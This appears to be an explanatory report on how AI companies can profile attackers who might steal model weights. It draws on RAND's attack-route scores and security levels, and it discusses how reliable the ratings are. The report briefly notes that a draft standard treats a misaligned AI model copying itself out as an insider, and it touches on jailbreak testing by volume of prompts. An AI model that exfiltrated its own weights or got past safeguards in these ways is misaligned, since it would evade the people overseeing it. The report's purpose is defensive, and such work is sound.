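| Route to the weights | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a flaw that has a patch the company hasn't installed | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
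| Deceiving employees | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and exploiting an unknown flaw | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribing or persuading an employee | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Reaching a network with no outside connection | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Getting an agent hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Copying the model through its answers | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Each score is for one operation against an average technology company that has only widely available protections. If the route is to beat a particular defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, RAND assumes the company has it. An attack counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if they need other attacks to reach them. The 5 for deceiving employees therefore doesn't mean a criminal gang has an 80% chance of stealing a model.

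The ratings draw on RAND's interviews with 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at leading AI companies, eight of them in security. Six worked on information security for governments, six worked in the security industry, four were independent AI experts who had worked at leading AI organisations, and two specialised in insider threats. RAND asked them for scores, showed them draft results and held workshops to debate them. Most commented on fewer than half of the routes, and RAND encouraged them to concentrate on scores they thought were wrong. RAND then chose a "center of mass" of their opinions, ignoring opinions that recorded attacks contradicted. An expert who didn't comment on a score may have agreed with it or had no view, so expert opinion was probably less settled than the table suggests.

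To choose defences, RAND treats a route as feasible for a tier if the tier's score for it is above 1. It assigns measures against that route to the lowest security level whose tier can use it. By this rule, amateurs can use 10 of the 38 routes, OC2 attackers 15, OC3 attackers 29, OC4 attackers 37 and OC5 attackers all of them. (RAND writes that eight routes are open only to the top two tiers, but its table has nine.) The largest jump is from OC2 to OC3, where the scores for bribery and extortion both rise from 1 to 4. A company that confuses these two tiers will misjudge the feasibility of 14 routes. Confusing OC4 with OC5 changes the feasibility of only one, although the two tiers still differ in their scores on the other routes and in the cost of the defences.

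A score of 1 can also mislead a company with many attackers. If ten attackers act independently and each has a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65%. This matters most for the lower tiers, because there are far more amateurs than top-priority state operations.

Some of the scores are probably out of date. RAND marked seven routes as likely to change quickly: deceiving employees, cracking passwords and all five attacks specific to AI. For attackers below the top tier, it scored both forms of copying a model through its answers at 2 or lower. The 2026 campaigns against Claude suggest that this score is now too low for a well-funded company, although the number of answers collected doesn't show how closely the copies match the original.

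### The five security levels

RAND's levels are cumulative, so a company at level 3 also needs everything in levels 1 and 2.

| Level | Main additions for protecting weights |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Multifactor login, access logs, standard commercial security products |
| SL2 | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews, rewards for reporting flaws |
| SL3 | Fewer people with access, interfaces that make copying difficult, approval by more than one person, an insider-threat programme |
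| SL4 | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, memory protected while the model runs, integrity tests for employees |
| SL5 | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, protection equivalent to that for top-secret material |

Higher levels also require more redundancy, with two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, because a state may have a secret way through any one of them. RAND thinks SL1 to SL4 would "likely" stop most operations by the matching tier, but claims only that SL5 "could plausibly" do so. In 2024 it considered SL5 impossible to achieve and expected companies to need help from national security agencies.

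A company can't make up for a missing defence by spending more elsewhere. If it has excellent software but leaves a second copy of the weights on a poorly protected server, attackers will target that copy. An average of a company's security scores can therefore be as misleading as an average of an attacker's. A company also can't call itself SL4 just because it has bought a few SL4 products.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2. They disagreed about the higher levels: some thought the SL3 measures were enough to stop everyone, while others thought no system would seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Some also wanted to limit access to the weights to a few dozen people at most, which others thought unnecessary or impractical. A company should therefore treat the highest levels as informed proposals. No one has shown that a company with all the SL4 measures stops OC4 operations.

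EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) says security reviews rated Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below level 3 of 5. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, the reviews used RAND's scale, and the Financial Times got the ratings from two people familiar with the matter. Faisal adds that level 3 keeps out criminals but not skilled state hackers. If the companies are just below it, some criminals might get through too. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, simply puts them below level 3. All three articles retell the same Financial Times report, so they count as one piece of evidence.

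### Protecting know-how

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the method from weights to know-how. They list 44 routes, six of them new, such as drawing a researcher into revealing something in conversation, reading a screen over someone's shoulder, and exploiting what former employees know. These six matter little for weights, which run to terabytes, but they matter more for know-how because a valuable training technique may fit into a few sentences.

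Their ratings came from 20 specialists at a workshop in May 2025, half of whom attended remotely. The specialists answered yes or no to whether each attack was feasible and whether defences could reduce it, and the researchers converted the combined answers to a five-point scale. A middling score may therefore mean that the specialists disagreed, whereas a 3 in RAND's earlier table means roughly even odds. The researchers also compared the perceived strength of attackers and defences at each level, and used the gaps to adjust the levels.

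The main addition is compartmentalisation, dividing knowledge so that no one person has all of it. At level 2, teams share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it. Level 3 has formal compartments with lists of authorised people. At level 4, cryptography separates the compartments, so a spy who gets hired can reach only one area. At level 5, researchers may have to live on site, and nobody is allowed to work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. That limit is a serious drawback because AI researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas.

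Whether such measures are worthwhile depends partly on what the attacker could do with the information. A rival AI company could use a stolen training method immediately. An amateur would need computing power, data and engineers to use it, but could sell it to someone who has them. The value of these measures also depends on how long the secret will last. It makes little sense to spend three years building a facility to protect a technique that competitors will probably discover within six months.

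### Preparing for the top tier

Some defences take so long to build that a company has to start before the attacker arrives. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) concentrate on these defences in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft from March. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants AI companies to be able to reach Security Level 5 (SL5) by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. The group also plans a roadmap, according to *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page from the Institute for Security and Technology.

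The draft describes a network with no outside connections. The network keeps the weights in "enclaves", each in a single building, where computers run only approved and signed code. A physical limit on outgoing data is meant to prevent theft even if every other defence fails. Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes and only 1 gigabyte can leave each day. An attacker with full control of the enclave would need 2,000 days, or about five and a half years, to send them out. The limit works equally well against an amateur and a state, as long as nobody can bypass it or remove a disk.

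The same limit would make it hard to train one model across several sites, because the sites have to exchange huge amounts of data. Thiergart and colleagues suggest carrying encrypted storage devices between buildings but acknowledge this may be impractical. They are also unsure whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, or whether anyone can reliably detect training data that a skilled attacker has poisoned. Current AI chips are another obstacle. The draft notes that commercial manufacturers don't design the chips' protections to withstand physical attacks, and that new hardware features take years to develop.

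These plans depend on the attacker's aims as well as its tier. The draft would use one set of building requirements if the main worry is theft of weights and encryption keys, and a broader set if the company also fears sabotage or theft of know-how. The draft also treats a misaligned AI model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider, although this version has no measures specific to that case.

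Because of the long lead times, a company has to act on a forecast of its attackers that could easily be wrong. It can reduce the risk by paying first for whatever keeps SL5 possible, such as a suitable site and a say in the design of future chips, and delaying the measures that slow down research. RAND similarly advises companies to complete one level before spending heavily on the next, but to start early on anything they can't finish quickly.

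### Attackers who fit no single level

RAND's method works best when the company can place its attacker in one tier. When an attacker's ratings for capability, intent and targeting differ, Bodeau and colleagues let the organisation choose how to combine them. It must use the same rule for every attacker it considers relevant. Otherwise, it could justify its budget by taking the highest rating for an attacker it already wants to defend against and the lowest for one that would be expensive to stop.

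In one example from Bodeau and colleagues, an extremist group picks a target known for weak security so that it can use old attack methods and save its few new ones. An investigator who saw only this attack would underestimate the group. The researchers note that some organisations therefore assume an attacker is holding something back. They encourage this assumption at the higher levels of preparation.

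They have a firmer rule for resources that several parts of an organisation share, which is to prepare for the worst attacker that any of those parts faces. Suppose an AI company's customer-service team worries about criminals and its research team about a foreign state. If both use the same login system, the company should protect it against the state. The customer-service team can protect its own database against criminals if the networks are properly separated. Without that separation, a state could use the weaker system to reach the stronger one, so the company would have to protect everything against the state.

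### Same average, different defences

The criminal group and the insider from the questionnaire example both average 2.83. The group has more skill, money and people, while the insider has more knowledge and access. Both belong in OC3, but RAND scored each route for whichever OC3 attacker would be best at it. The OC3 column therefore combines a criminal group's ability to break in with an employee's access. A company that expects only one of the two should look at each route separately.

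A rough assessment of five common measures shows how much the choice depends on the profile.

| Measure | Criminal group | Insider |
|---|---|---|
| Patch quickly and shut down forgotten servers | Strong effect, because these are its easiest ways in | Weak, because the insider can already log in |
| Require a hardware key at login | Strong against stolen passwords | Weak, because the insider has a key |
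| Require two people to approve access to the weights | Moderate, because the group must now control two accounts | Strong, unless a colleague helps |
| Let staff run the model only through an interface that never releases its weights | Moderate, because the group may find a flaw in it | Strong, because this insider lacks the skill to break it |
| Look for unusual behaviour by staff accounts | Moderate | Moderate, because the insider knows what looks normal |

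Spending the company's whole budget on the first two measures would barely hinder the insider. The next two would make stealing the weights harder for both attackers, but they wouldn't stop the group from breaking into the rest of the network and demanding a ransom. RAND also notes that measures against insiders help against outsiders who take over an employee's account or device. So once a company has the basics in place, it makes sense to start with the measures that protect the weights from insiders.

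RAND's SL3 includes the measures needed against both the group and the insider, so a company that reaches the full level doesn't have to choose which to defend against. Getting there takes time, however, and the profile can help the company decide what to do first. The group might also recruit the insider. Two-person approval is especially useful against this, because the group would have to recruit two people.

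### Setting the terms of a security test

Before relying on its defences, a company should have testers attack them with about as much time, money and knowledge as the likely attacker has in the profile. Testers with much less may fail where the attacker would succeed. If they have much more, the company may pay to fix weaknesses that none of its likely attackers could find.

Zhang works out what each attribute in his matrix means for testing AI models, and most of the reasoning also applies to tests of a company's defences:

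- **Skill.** Testers who represent a basic attacker might try jailbreak prompts. For an expert, they might also retrain the model or build software that tries thousands of prompts.
- **Knowledge.** Evaluators should give testers whatever the attacker already knows, so that the test doesn't end at a step the real attacker would find easy.
- **Organisation.** A group can divide the work and return to it over many sessions, which a test with one person in one sitting won't show.
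- **Infrastructure.** Evaluators should state which attacker the available software and equipment represent.
- **Money.** A cheap test may badly underestimate a rich attacker. Zhang cites research by the UK AI Security Institute in which AI models succeeded at more hacking tasks when they had a larger budget for computing.
- **Time.** Testers need time to get used to an unfamiliar system before the real test begins.

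Suppose the AI company uses Zhang's bands for money and wants to test its defences against the criminal group and the insider. The terms could be:

| | Test for the criminal group | Test for the insider |
|---|---|---|
| Testers | A team of security professionals with different roles | One employee with little technical skill |
| Starting access | A customer account | A normal staff login and laptop |
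| Knowledge of the model | Public documents | Internal documents and the location of the weights |
| Budget | $200,000 | $500 |
| Queries to the model | As many as the budget allows, through many accounts | A normal employee's allowance |
| Time | Three months | Three months, alongside normal work |
| Goal | Get from the internet to the weights | Take a copy out without anyone noticing |

Few companies will pay a team to test for three months. A company can shorten the test by giving the testers something an attacker would have to spend time getting, such as a password or a map of the network. The testers should note this in their report, because the test then shows what happens after a break-in, not how hard it is to break in. For SL3, RAND recommends an elite outside team with substantial funding and access to the system's design and code.

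Whether an attack succeeds can depend on how many queries the attacker sends. If one in every 100,000 prompts gets past a model's safeguards, and each attempt is independent, testers who send 10,000 prompts have only about a 10% chance of finding one that works, while an attacker who sends a million is almost certain to find one. At one cent per query, the test costs $100 and the attack $10,000, which is well within the group's budget. Limiting each account to 1,000 queries would force the attacker to use 1,000 accounts, but Alibaba's pool of nearly 5,000 shows that a large organisation can manage that.

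A company that faces both attackers needs both tests. A single test based on the average of their attributes would use somewhat skilled testers with some inside access, who would resemble neither attacker and could miss the main danger from each.

### When the profile changes the decision

A more accurate profile doesn't always lead to a different decision. Suppose a company can buy basic defences for $0.2 million a year or stronger ones for $1 million. The stronger defences also stop an attack that would cost the company $10 million. The extra $0.8 million a year pays for itself if the yearly probability of that attack is above 0.8 ÷ 10, or 8%.

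If the company thinks the probability is 2% and a better profile might raise this to 5%, it should buy the basic package either way. The profile matters only if it could move the estimate across the 8% threshold. An analyst should therefore work out the threshold first, and then investigate the attributes that could change the decision.

The company can use the same figures to estimate how much a profile is worth. Suppose it thinks the probability is equally likely to be 4% or 14%. The average is 9%, so without more information the company would buy the stronger package, at a cost of $1 million. If a perfect profile showed that the true figure was 4%, the company could buy the basic package and expect to lose $0.4 million a year to attacks, for a total of $0.6 million. If the figure was 14%, it would still pay $1 million. With the profile, it would spend $0.8 million on average, so it should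 pay at most $0.2 million a year for one. A real profile is worth less because it may be wrong, although the company could also use it for other decisions.

To turn a capability score into a yearly probability, the analyst also has to estimate how often attackers will try. Suppose a group like the criminal gang has a 25% chance of mounting an operation this year, and the decisive step has a RAND score of 2, or a 20% to 40% chance of success. If the other steps are easy, the yearly probability is between 5% and 10%, a range that includes the threshold. A score of 1 would make it 5% or less, and a score of 3 would make it 10% to 15%. In this case, the company should find out more about the group. It should also adjust the scores to account for its own defences, because RAND's figures are for a company with only basic protection.

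The threshold also depends on the other numbers. If the stronger package stopped only half of these attacks, the threshold would double to 16%. If the loss were $100 million, it would fall to 0.8%, and hardly any plausible profile would justify the basic package. Estimates of the loss can easily vary by a factor of ten, so for a very valuable model they may matter more than the attacker's exact score.

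The company may also leave out harm to other people. If stolen weights would cost the company $10 million and everyone else $190 million, the company's threshold is still 8%, but the threshold for society as a whole is 0.4%. At a probability of 3%, the company could reasonably refuse the stronger package on financial grounds, and a government could reasonably want it. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that Washington should treat the security of leading AI companies as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision. The gap between the two thresholds is a good reason to take this argument seriously, although it doesn't show which measures a government should require or who should pay for them.

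Companies also sometimes buy intelligence about attackers and then ignore it. *Measure Threat Informed Defense*, from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, scores how well a security programme uses such intelligence. The intelligence itself counts for 35% of the score, defensive measures for 40% and testing for 25%. In an invented example, a company has excellent intelligence but doesn't use it to decide which defences to buy, and its one yearly test isn't based on any particular attacker. The weights, which reflect what the centre calls its "best engineering judgment", are generous to such a company. It would score 35% for perfect intelligence alone, even if its profiles of attackers had no effect on its defences or testing.

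### Defending regardless of the attacker

Some security specialists would prefer to skip the profile and build good defences. The best argument for this is that many measures help against every attacker. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found several attacks that experts considered feasible even for amateurs, including the use of exposed passwords, badly configured systems and tampered software components. These attacks succeed mainly because of the defender's mistakes, which the company should fix whoever the attacker is. The researchers say companies can probably begin on the first three levels whatever threats they face.

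Shared standards work similarly. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley Rein, describes voluntary draft guidance from NIST for data centres that train and run AI models. The draft recommends continuously checking users and devices, giving each person only the access they need, and requiring human approval for critical steps such as putting a model into use. It discusses threats, but a data centre can adopt these measures without first deciding whether its most likely attacker is a criminal or a spy.

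A company can't profile a group it has never heard of, which is another reason not to rely on profiles. RAND also expects capable states to have methods that nobody else knows about. Independent layers of defence and limits on outgoing data help because they don't depend on predicting how the attacker will get in.

These are good reasons to adopt the basics without waiting for a profile. They don't help much in deciding on expensive measures such as shielded buildings, which are worth the cost only if a top state service is likely to attack. Even a standard package is designed for a certain kind of attacker. RAND's SL2, for example, doesn't cover insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks to a company at that level.

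The basics also draw on the same staff and money, so a company has to do some of them first. A firm with 200 unpatched servers and no control over who can copy its weights might reasonably start with the servers if it mainly fears the criminal group. It might start with the weights if it has just dismissed an angry engineer who still has a working login. In that case, it should cancel the login immediately, without waiting for a profile.

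## Testing whether the scores can be trusted

A company may spend millions because an attacker was rated 4 instead of 3. Before it does, it should make three checks, most of which are inexpensive: whether the score depends on an arbitrary choice of arithmetic, whether another rater would have given the same score, and whether past scores of this kind matched what later happened.

### When averaging reverses a ranking

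Averaging an ordinal scale can put attackers in the wrong order. Zhang's money tiers show this because they have dollar amounts behind them. Suppose group A ran three operations, all in tier 3 ($50,000 to $1 million). Group B ran one in tier 1 (under $1,000), one in tier 2 ($1,000 to $50,000) and one in tier 5 (over $10 million). By tier, A averages 3 and B about 2.7, so A looks richer. But A spent at most $1 million per operation, while B spent more than $3.3 million on average. This holds whatever the exact amounts were, because the top tier starts so far above the others.

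Skill has no unit, so nobody can check an average skill score in this way. In *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, Liddell and Kruschke (2018) looked at articles in three psychology journals that mentioned the term "Likert", and found that every article that analysed ordinal data treated the scores as quantities. They show that this can produce differences that don't exist, hide real ones, and reverse the order of two averages. In one of their examples, one of two films had the higher average rating, but an ordered-probit model favoured the other film and fitted the ratings much better. Such a model assumes that each rating reflects a hidden continuous quantity, and it estimates the cut-off points between the scores instead of spacing them evenly.

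The scale's upper limit can cause this kind of reversal. A group whose best operations far exceed the description of a 5 still gets only a 5 for them, while the low scores for its careless operations pull its average down. A less able but more consistent group can then have a higher average.

Averages still often work well enough. In *The Assignment of Numbers to Rank Order Categories*, Labovitz (1970) tried many sets of numbers that kept ranked categories in order, including 18 that a computer generated at random. Whichever set Labovitz treated as the true values, the others correlated with it so closely that the error was negligible. This is reassuring for a researcher looking for a pattern across hundreds of cases, but less helpful to a company comparing two attackers, because a few pairs can be in the wrong order even when the correlation is very high.

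A company can test its ranking by changing the numbers while keeping their order. The table shows this test for the criminal group and the insider from the questionnaire example.

| Numbers for answers 1 to 5 | Criminal group's average | Insider's average | Who ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2.83 | 2.83 | Neither |
| 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 4.00 | 7.17 | Insider |
| 1, 3, 4, 4.5, 5 | 3.75 | 2.92 | Criminal group |

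The form can't rank these two attackers, so the company should compare them item by item. If one attacker scores at least as high as another on every item and higher on one, renumbering the scores can't reverse their order. The company can also drop one item at a time and see whether the ranking changes. If it doesn't, that may only mean the item had little weight, as may have been the case when Anthropic removed sophistication from its risk score.

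Anyone with a large set of ratings can fit an ordinal model instead, and Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) explain how to do so in the statistical language R. Five attackers and two raters provide too little data to estimate the cut-off points, so the renumbering test is more useful.

### What a single score hides

Many organisations put attackers or attacks into a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one side and impact on the other. Scoring methods like this are popular because they are easy to use. But *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009) summarises Douglas Hubbard's argument that many of the common ones are flawed. A simple example shows the main problems. Suppose a company scores likelihood from 1 to 5 in steps of 20 percentage points and loss from 1 to 5 in steps of $2 million, then multiplies the two scores.

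| Attack | Yearly chance | Loss | Scores | Product | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 21% | $2.1 million | 2 and 2 | 4 | $0.44 million |
| B | 39% | $3.9 million | 2 and 2 | 4 | $1.52 million |
| C | 41% | $2.1 million | 3 and 2 | 6 | $0.86 million |
| D | 19% | $9.9 million | 1 and 5 | 5 | $1.88 million |

A and B land in the same cell, although B's expected loss is more than three times A's. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) calls this problem range compression. It uses the term risk inversion for cases like C and D, where C ranks above D although D's expected loss is more than twice C's. The paper lists 22 other problems.

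Inversions are especially likely when the most harmful attacks are the rarest. In bad cases, ranking the attacks at random would be better than ranking them with the matrix. This is a serious concern for attacker profiles, because amateurs try constantly and usually do little damage, while a top state service rarely makes a company its priority but could take everything.

A score that includes the attacker's tier hides even more. *Towards Principled Analysis and Mitigation of Space Cyber Risks* (2025) describes a method for space systems that assigns a likelihood from 1 to 5 based on the attacker's motivation, the difficulty of the attack, and the attacker's place on a seven-tier scale. The method also assumes that attackers are more motivated to attack more critical systems. A reader can't tell whether a 3 means a determined amateur with an easy target or a state service with little interest.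 The paper objects that calculations with likelihoods should obey the laws of probability, under which a likelihood must be between 0 and 1.

Raters can also lose distinctions by avoiding the ends of a scale. An article in JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine, lists this "centering bias" among the known faults of risk matrices. If nobody gives a 1 or a 5, a five-point scale effectively has only three points. A company can check for this by counting how often its raters use each score.

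Krisper would abandon risk matrices and use fully quantitative methods. *How to Measure Cyber Resilience of an Autonomous Agent* (2021) describes one, in which experts give a probability from 0 to 100% and a separate range for the impact, then update both as data come in. The paper acknowledges that these estimates are still subjective. But people can check a series of 20% estimates against how often the predicted events happen, which they can't do with a series of 2s unless somebody has defined what a 2 means.

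A matrix is fine for displaying results if the company keeps the underlying estimates. To check whether a cell hides important differences, the company can calculate the lowest and highest expected loss that the cell allows. For the cell containing A and B, these are $0.4 million and $1.6 million a year. If stronger defences would cost an extra $0.8 million a year and stop the attack completely, they would be worth buying against B but not against A, so the company can't make that decision from the cell.

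### How consistently people score

No published study appears to have asked several people to score the same attackers separately and reported how well they agreed. The closest evidence is only analogous and comes from people who scored software flaws, malicious emails and reports of attacks. A rater can read a description of a software flaw, but much of an attacker's capability is hidden, so agreement about attackers could easily be worse.

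The most informative of these studies concerns the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which companies use to rate the severity of software flaws. Raters choose from fixed answers to eight questions, and a formula turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023), Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues asked 196 people who use CVSS at work to rate four flaws each. For a flaw in the Chrome browser, about 70% said that an attacker could exploit it over a network, and 30% said that the attack was local. Raters also disagreed about whether an attack affects anything beyond the vulnerable component, splitting about 60 to 40 on all five flaws for which the researchers examined this question.

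Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated two of the same flaws again, along with two that were new to them. Overall, 68% of them changed a severity rating, and about 35% to 55% changed their rating of any given flaw. A single rater's score can therefore change over time, even when no colleague disagrees with it.

Wunder and colleagues chose questions that experts had called problematic, so CVSS as a whole is probably more consistent than their results suggest. The retest also included only volunteers. But the vulnerabilities were of common types, and most participants said the descriptions were clear, so unfamiliar cases and poor descriptions don't explain much of the disagreement.

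Years of experience with CVSS made no difference to how often people chose the correct answers. People who consulted the official documentation while scoring did better, but about 30% of participants had never read it. A company that wants consistent scores should therefore put the definitions on the scoring form rather than rely on raters' experience.

Raters may be unsure of their answers. In *The Effect of Security Education and Expertise on Security Assessments* (2018), 73 people rated 30 flaws and said they were confident in 39% of their assessments. Professionals and security students were confident about half the time, and computer science students about a quarter of the time. A form that records only the score omits this information.

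### Calculating agreement

When two analysts sort attackers into low, medium and high capability, the percentage of identical scores can overstate their agreement, because people who guess will sometimes match. Cohen's kappa corrects for this.

| | Second analyst: low | Second analyst: medium | Second analyst: high | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First analyst: low** | 6 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| **First analyst: medium** | 2 | 5 | 1 | 8 |
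| **First analyst: high** | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| **Total** | 8 | 8 | 4 | 20 |

The two analysts agree on 6 + 5 + 3 = 14 attackers, or 70%. Each analyst rates 40% of the attackers low, 40% medium and 20% high. If they had assigned labels at random in these proportions, they would both have chosen "low" for 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of attackers, "medium" for another 16% and "high" for 4%. They would therefore have agreed on 36% of attackers by chance.

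kappa = (0.70 − 0.36) ÷ (1 − 0.36) = 0.53

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so these analysts were just over halfway from chance to perfect agreement. The estimate is rough because it is based on only 20 attackers, and its 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.8.

Ordinary kappa treats a disagreement between low and medium the same as one between low and high. Weighted kappa counts smaller disagreements less. On a three-step scale, linear weights count a one-step difference as half a full disagreement, and quadratic weights count it as a quarter. For the same 20 attackers, kappa is 0.63 with linear weights and 0.73 with quadratic weights. The choice of weights made a similar difference in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), in which two assessors scored the strength of 30 security controls from 0 to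 3. They matched exactly on 60% of the controls and were within one step on 96.7%. Kappa was 0.58 with linear weights and 0.73 with quadratic weights. A reported kappa of 0.73 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the weights.

Kappa can also be very low when nearly all attackers belong in one tier. Suppose two analysts rate the same 18 of 20 attackers low, and each rates a different one of the remaining two high. They agree on 90% of the attackers, but kappa is about −0.05. The low kappa is a fair warning, because the company presumably wanted to find the dangerous attacker and its analysts disagree about who that is. A company should publish the whole table of ratings, since neither the percentage nor kappa shows this disagreement on its own.

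### What improves agreement

People agree more when they count things than when they judge quality. Longtchi, Montañez Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Psychological Sophistication of Malicious Emails*, trained four doctoral students in cybersecurity to grade 1,036 emails. The students counted eight kinds of cues, such as phrases that create urgency. They also judged, from 0 to 5, how well the attacker had used each of seven broader tactics, such as making the message seem familiar. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but can handle more than two raters and missing scores. Alpha was 0.712 for the counts and 0.605 for the judgements, just above the 0.6 threshold below which scores are unreliable according to the researchers' own guide.

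The researchers then removed 2,384 grades that were far from the others, about 4% of the total, and the figures rose to 0.822 and 0.768. Deleting disagreements raises a measure of agreement, so the earlier figures better show how far an individual grader can be trusted. In one case, the students gave an email 1, 2, 2 and 5 for familiarity, and the researchers dropped the 5. With an attacker profile, the rater who gives the odd score may be the only one who has dealt with that group before, so the company should ask that rater for the reason before discarding the score.

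Precise descriptions of each score help raters agree. In *An Evaluation of the Semantic Understanding Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Sun, Yao and colleagues, 2026), three security specialists scored how well the intent behind pieces of web attack code had been explained. Their weighted kappas, a measure of agreement, ranged from 0.22 to 0.41 at first and from 0.53 to 0.65 after the researchers gave them firmer definitions. The kappas rose to between 0.93 and 0.97 after a further round with discussion, but Sun and colleagues don't count this as evidence of reliability, since the specialists had already talked through their differences.

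Raters can agree closely when they have a good rubric. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) reports a test in which eight people rated threats to a payment system for AI agents, after two practice examples. Their severity bands matched the original rater's in 111 of 120 ratings. The questionnaire specified which version of the system to consider for each threat, which probably removed one source of disagreement.

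Training alone may not produce agreement on an item that requires a lot of judgement. In *An Empirical Study on Using Large Language Models* (2023), pairs of analysts practised on reports of software supply-chain attacks until they agreed consistently, but then reached a kappa of only 0.34 on the attacks' impacts. In *CTI2TTP* (2026), annotators reached 0.76 when marking which attack techniques appeared in each sentence of threat reports, though mapping a whole incident to ATT&CK leaves more room for disagreement.

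Raters may also be answering different questions. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) describes two groups of experts who estimated how much AI models would help cybercriminals create malware. One group gave higher probabilities because it thought a model's success at hard security puzzles would be a big advantage in practice. The groups were small, so the size of the gap means little. But the researchers also noticed that individual experts made different assumptions about the scenario, which more training in how to use the scale would not have fixed.

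Disagreement between experts is also different from each expert's own doubt, as *Exploring how Component Factors and their Uncertainty Affect Judgements of Risk* (2019) points out. Two raters who both answer "3, but anything from 2 to 4 is possible" agree with each other, though both are very unsure. If one is certain the answer is 2 and the other is certain it is 4, they are probably using different evidence or definitions.

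A company can run its own test like this:

1. Choose about 20 attacker files from different tiers, and remove the attackers' names so that a famous name doesn't influence the scores.
2. Have two analysts score them separately, giving a best answer, a range and any assumptions for each item.
3. Make an agreement table for each item before the analysts discuss their answers.
4. Find out whether each disagreement comes from different evidence, a different reading of the item, or a different judgement. Rewrite the items that people read differently.
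5. Test the new wording on other files, since the analysts now remember the first set.
6. After six to nine months, have the same analysts score some of the old files again, mixed with new ones.

The amount of agreement needed depends on the decision the scores will inform. A company should settle a disagreement over whether an attacker is OC2 or OC3 before one over whether an attacker is OC4 or OC5, because the difference between OC2 and OC3 changes the feasibility of many more of RAND's routes to the model weights.

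### Checking scores against events

Two analysts can agree and both be wrong, particularly if they have read the same report. To find out whether scores are accurate, the company has to compare them with later events. A tier alone doesn't predict any event, so the analyst has to turn it into a probability that a specific event will happen by a set date. The analyst might write, "There is a 40% chance that, by 31 December 2027, a government agency or the victim will confirm that this group broke into an AI developer's internal network." The statement should also specify who decides whether the event happened and which evidence counts.

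The Brier score measures how accurate such forecasts were. For each forecast, the analyst subtracts the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't) from the probability and squares the result. The Brier score is the average of these squares. A perfect score is 0, and always forecasting 50% gives 0.25. Suppose an analyst made forecasts about four groups.

| Group | Forecast | Did it happen? | Squared error |
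|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | Yes | 0.09 |
| 2 | 40% | No | 0.16 |
| 3 | 20% | Yes | 0.64 |
| 4 | 10% | No | 0.01 |
| **Average** | | | **0.225** |

The analyst's score should be compared with that of someone who knew nothing about these four groups. If about 30% of similar groups had done this in earlier years, that person could have forecast 30% for each group and scored 0.29. The analyst did better, so the profiles added some information. But if group 3 had not succeeded, the analyst's score would have been 0.075. Four forecasts are far too few to judge anyone, and a company would need at least several dozen.

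Profiles of attackers are harder to test in this way than weather forecasts. A capable group may not attack, and then a forecast based on its capability looks wrong even if the capability estimate was right. Analysts can partly avoid this problem with conditional forecasts, such as "If this group obtains an employee's login, there is a 30% chance that it will reach the weights within a month." They don't score the forecast if the group never gets a login. Capable attackers are also more likely to escape detection, so analysts who underrate them may get better Brier scores than they deserve.

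The top tier will rarely produce enough events to score. For lower tiers, the company can hire testers to imitate an attacker and compare their success rate with the predicted probability. RAND's scores suit this test because each one corresponds to a range of probabilities. If ten teams with the resources of an OC2 attacker each try a route that RAND scored 2 for that tier, about two to four should succeed against a company with the basic defences that RAND assumed. Few companies can pay for ten teams, but several companies could pool their results.

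A faster test is to give analysts old files that stop at a certain date and ask what the group did next. The answers are already available, so the company can score dozens of forecasts in a week. The analysts must not know what happened, which rules out famous cases. If a language model makes the forecasts, even obscure cases may be in its training data.

A study of a related subject gives reason for caution about expert rankings. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compared experts' ranking of risks to applications built on language models with a ranking based on recorded incidents. Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement, was 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57, so the agreement may be no better than chance. Only 17 risks had enough data to compare. The experts could still be right about some risks, because incident records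 miss attacks that nobody noticed or reported.

### Giving more weight to better forecasters

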